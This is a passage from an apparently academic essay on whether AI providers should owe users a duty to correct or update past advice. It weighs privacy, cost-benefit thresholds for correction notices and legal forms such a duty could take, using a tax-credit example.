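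Keeping only a short summary would protect privacy better, but it might leave a model unable to correct its advice. *Reclaim Evaluation* (2026) tested whether models could repair an earlier wrong answer when prompted that something was wrong. Models that still had the original source recovered the right answer in nearly all arithmetic problems and in 76% to 82% of logic problems. Models with a compressed memory that had lost the source gained nothing from the prompt. Having the source also protected models against misleading corrections, and two leading models rejected a confident but false value in every trial. This suggests that re-checking old advice is safer when the original facts are available. For the tax credit, those facts are the user's salary and the course brochure, and the user might want the salary deleted.

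A provider could avoid reading chats by publishing a machine-readable description of an error, which an app on the user's device could compare with the conversations saved there. Software tools already check a project's dependencies against published flaws in a similar way. The provider would, however, lose the human check on draft notices. Some companies might also use privacy as an excuse. Lange distinguishes designs chosen to protect privacy, which limit what a company must know, from designs chosen to keep the company ignorant. Lange also concedes that an obligation to know gives the developer more power over users, because it has to watch them more closely.

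The objection is strong if the duty would force providers to store conversations they would otherwise delete, but much weaker if a provider already saves chats by default for its own products and deleting a chat also ends the duty.

A duty to update might lead AI providers to give vaguer answers. Alito predicted that companies facing such a duty would replace forecasts with expressions of hope. The Free Speech Center's *How does the First Amendment govern liability for AI* recounts a similar concern in the mushroom case, where the court feared that liability for books could "seriously inhibit those who wish to share thoughts and theories". An assistant that answered every tax question by telling users to consult a professional would not help people who cannot afford one, and they may outnumber the people harmed by wrong answers.

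Competition limits this danger. A company can stop issuing forecasts and keep its customers, but people use an assistant to get specific answers, so a provider that stopped giving them would risk losing customers. The danger also depends on the size of the penalty. A duty to send a message costs much less than liability for every loss, and in variant (b), where nobody made a mistake, there is little reason to add damages. The New York bill would also lower the risk by sparing a company that repairs the harm.

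These replies don't fully answer the objection. Providers can stop giving advice on a subject altogether, and competition may not prevent this if they all do it. Compliance costs also fall hardest on small firms. Eugene Volokh made this point on The Volokh Conspiracy about liability for defective AI design, arguing that it might discourage potential rivals that can't afford to risk litigation.

**Users can ask again.** Doing so takes little effort, and a person about to spend thousands of dollars has good reason to check. This objection largely succeeds in variant (d), because the user knows about the raise and the provider may not. It is weaker in variant (b), where the user has no reason to suspect a change, and in variant (a), where the assistant may repeat its misreading.

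People also review less than they could. *Habermolt* (2026) describes a platform where AI representatives join discussions on behalf of their users. Users could revise what their representative had contributed, and a weekly email prompted them to review it, but most revised nothing. Correcting the system's memory improved later contributions, but earlier ones stayed wrong until the user found and changed each one. The evidence is limited, covering 48 actions by 13 users over 22 days.

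A duty to update could also save time overall. If 50,000 people asked about the credit and each spent two minutes checking again, they would spend about 1,700 hours in total, and most would learn that nothing had changed for them. The provider has to discover the new statute only once, although it then has to find the people affected.

Frequent notices can tire users. Kelley and colleagues conclude that regular users do not need to see the same warning about mistakes with every prompt, though new users may need it more often. Ferrario and Hatherley argue that disclosing every update to a system would bury users in trivia, while disclosing none would leave them unaware that the system they rely on has changed. They propose that companies measure a system on several dimensions, such as accuracy and robustness, and notify users when a change crosses a threshold that matters for the users' work.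 They leave the thresholds to judgement in each case. Thresholds for correction notices can be more definite, because a wrong answer often costs the user an amount of money that can be estimated.

### When a notice does more good than harm

A notice is worth sending if its expected benefit is greater than its expected cost:

*q* × *r* × *a* × *L* > *c* + (1 − *q*) × *h*

- *q* is the precision of the notices.
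- *r* is the chance that the recipient reads the notice.
- *a* is the chance that a reader acts in time.
- *L* is the loss that the reader then avoids.
- *c* is the cost of sending one notice.
- *h* is the average harm that a false notice does to its recipient, such as wasted time or needless worry.

Suppose that 40% of recipients read the notice, half of those act in time and each avoids a loss of $500. Sending costs $0.10 and a false notice does $2 of harm. These values are assumptions. A notice that goes to the right person is then worth $100 on average (0.4 × 0.5 × $500), and the result depends on precision:

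| Precision | Expected benefit per notice | Expected cost per notice | Worth sending? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8% | $1.80 | $2.06 | No |
| 15% | $15 | $1.80 | Yes |
| 42% | $42 | $1.26 | Yes |
| 95% | $95 | $0.20 | Yes |

The top row is the crude search of 100 million conversations, and the 42% row is the search that first filtered for people who had mentioned the credit. With these values, a notice passes at any precision above about 2.1%, so the crude search fails only narrowly. It would pass if the loss were $575, or if only the people who read a false notice suffered the $2 of harm, which would cut the expected cost to $0.89.

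A threshold of 2.1% is low enough to be suspicious. It would permit a provider to bother 97 people in order to reach two. Two of the assumptions are probably too generous to the notice:

- Some recipients of a false notice may believe it. If 2% of them gave up a $500 credit to which they were entitled, *h* would rise from $2 to $12 and the threshold to about 11%.
- Some affected users would have found out anyway. If two-thirds would have, roughly as with the emails about Heartbleed, the benefit falls by two-thirds and the threshold rises to about 6%.

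With both changes, the threshold is about 27%. The filtered search is still well above it, and the crude one is far below. Fatigue raises the threshold further. If a false notice makes someone one percentage point less likely to read a later genuine notice of the same value, that adds $2.50 (0.01 × 0.5 × $500) to the false notice's cost.

Notices about small losses need much better targeting. For a $20 error, with the other values unchanged, precision would have to exceed 35%. For a dangerous drug dose, *L* is so large that even a poorly targeted notice may pass, but *h* is larger too, because a patient with a correct dose might stop taking a medicine they need.

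The rule leaves out the cost of finding the errors. Employees could read every draft from the crude search in about 3,400 hours and send only the 1,800 correct ones. At $50 an hour, that would cost about $170,000 and save users about $180,000, so the review would barely pay for itself, even before counting the loss of privacy.

The rule also adds up gains and losses regardless of who bears them. The provider pays for the search and the message, while the user keeps the $500. A provider that counted only its own money would send few notices except to keep its customers' goodwill, which is the main economic argument for a legal duty. In variant (a), where the assistant made the mistake, some people would say the provider owes the user a warning even if it costs slightly more than it saves. That view gives a reason, independent of fraud law, to make the duty to correct stricter than the duty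 to update.

### Forms a duty could take

Emailing every affected user is only one form a duty could take. The possible forms differ in what the provider has to store and who they reach.

| Form | What the provider needs | Who benefits | Variants it suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dated answer with an expiry | A reliable date for the source | Anyone who reads the date | (b) |
| Public corrections log | A description of the error | People and programs that check it | (a), (b) |
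| Notice of a known systematic error | Saved chats and contact details | Users whom the provider can identify | (a), serious cases of (b) |
| Opt-in monitoring | The question that the user wants watched | Users who accept the offer | (b) |
| Raising the error at the next contact | Saved chats or memory | Users who return in time | (a), (b), (d) |
| Notice ordered by a regulator | A list of customers | Customers whom the order covers | Serious cases of (a) |

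**Dated answers** would cost providers the least. The assistant would give the date of the rule it relied on and say when to check again, for example "before you pay in June". The date stays with the answer if the user copies it into a document, and it works for people without accounts. In the terms of the securities cases, the answer would no longer be "alive" when the law changed. The date has to be the source's, not the conversation's. When ChatGPT missed the new deduction for tips in early 2026, adding that day's date would have made the answer more misleading. The time to check again should depend on how often the fact changes, since an identical expiry date on every answer would become boilerplate. If the assistant misread the rule, a date to check again doesn't protect a user who acts before then.

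**A public corrections log** would list each known error with the dates, the kind of question and the right answer. Few individuals would read it, judging by the response to press releases about household products, but software would. Consensus cited far fewer retracted papers once it added retraction data, and other companies' chatbots could use a log of AI errors in the same way. The log would require no personal data. Apart from a dated answer, it is the only form that a developer of open-weight models could offer to people who run them at home. Providers may resist because a complete log would show competitors and lawyers how often their systems fail.

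**Notices of known systematic errors** are the closest equivalent to the duty to correct. They suit errors that an assistant repeated to many people and the provider can describe exactly. The invented Cursor policy would have been an ideal case. For the tax credit, the provider would narrow the search and then word the notice conditionally, which would lower *h*, the harm of a mistaken notice. This form does the most for people who never return to the assistant, but it works only if precision is high.

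**Opt-in monitoring** avoids the problem of precision because the user identifies the question to be checked. After answering in March, the assistant would offer to check the income limit again on June 1. By accepting, the user would also give consent and set the deadline. The provider could charge for this, as investment advisers do when they agree to monitor a portfolio, and would be responsible if it missed the change. But users who are confident in an answer have little reason to accept the offer. If the low use of the review tools on *Habermolt* is typical, opt-in monitoring would mostly protect people who were already careful.

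**Raising the error at the next contact** needs no separate message, because the assistant would mention it when the user returned, perhaps to ask about something else. *When Memory Updates but Behavior Does Not* (2026) describes a check that providers could adapt. Before the assistant replies, a second pass lists the premises of the draft answer, marks each as valid, stale or unknown, and rates how much it matters. The check also starts from everything that has changed about the user and tests whether the draft depends on it, because a draft can rely on premises it doesn't state. For example, "yes, the credit applies" can depend on the user's income without mentioning it. The researchers designed the check for new answers, and a provider would have to run it on saved ones.

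This form offers more than the others in variant (d), in which the user's own income changed. But *STALE* (2026) points out that people may never announce such changes, so the system has to infer them from indirect evidence. A user who asks how to celebrate a promotion has probably had a raise, but the assistant would be guessing at the amount. Some users would welcome the reminder about the tax credit, while others would find it intrusive. Anyone who did not open the assistant between May and June would not receive it.

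**Notices ordered by a regulator** matter most when a company has refused to act. The FTC's settlement with DoNotPay included such a notice. *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance* (2026) notes a general rule for leaks in the GDPR, which requires companies to report a breach to the authorities within 72 hours and, where applicable, to tell the people affected. Companies therefore already have to notify individuals after some failures, though it is usually easier to identify whose data leaked than who received false advice.

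The AI Act gives authorities a related power over systems that present a risk. *The Law of Stop* (2026) quotes Article 79, which obliges authorities to make the operator bring such a system into compliance, withdraw it or recall it within 15 working days at most. Those words would have to be read broadly to cover an order to write to past users. In the United States, AEI's *AI speech is protected but not immune from liability* expects courts to apply intermediate scrutiny to many disclosure requirements. The government would have to show a substantial interest unrelated to suppressing speech, and the law could not burden substantially more speech than necessary. Under that test, an order to notify only the users identified by a narrow search would be easier to defend than an order to notify everyone who had ever asked about tax.

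Regulators are also slow. Some DoNotPay customers could have waited up to four and a half years for their email, but the user in variant (b) has a few weeks between the new law and the bill for the course.
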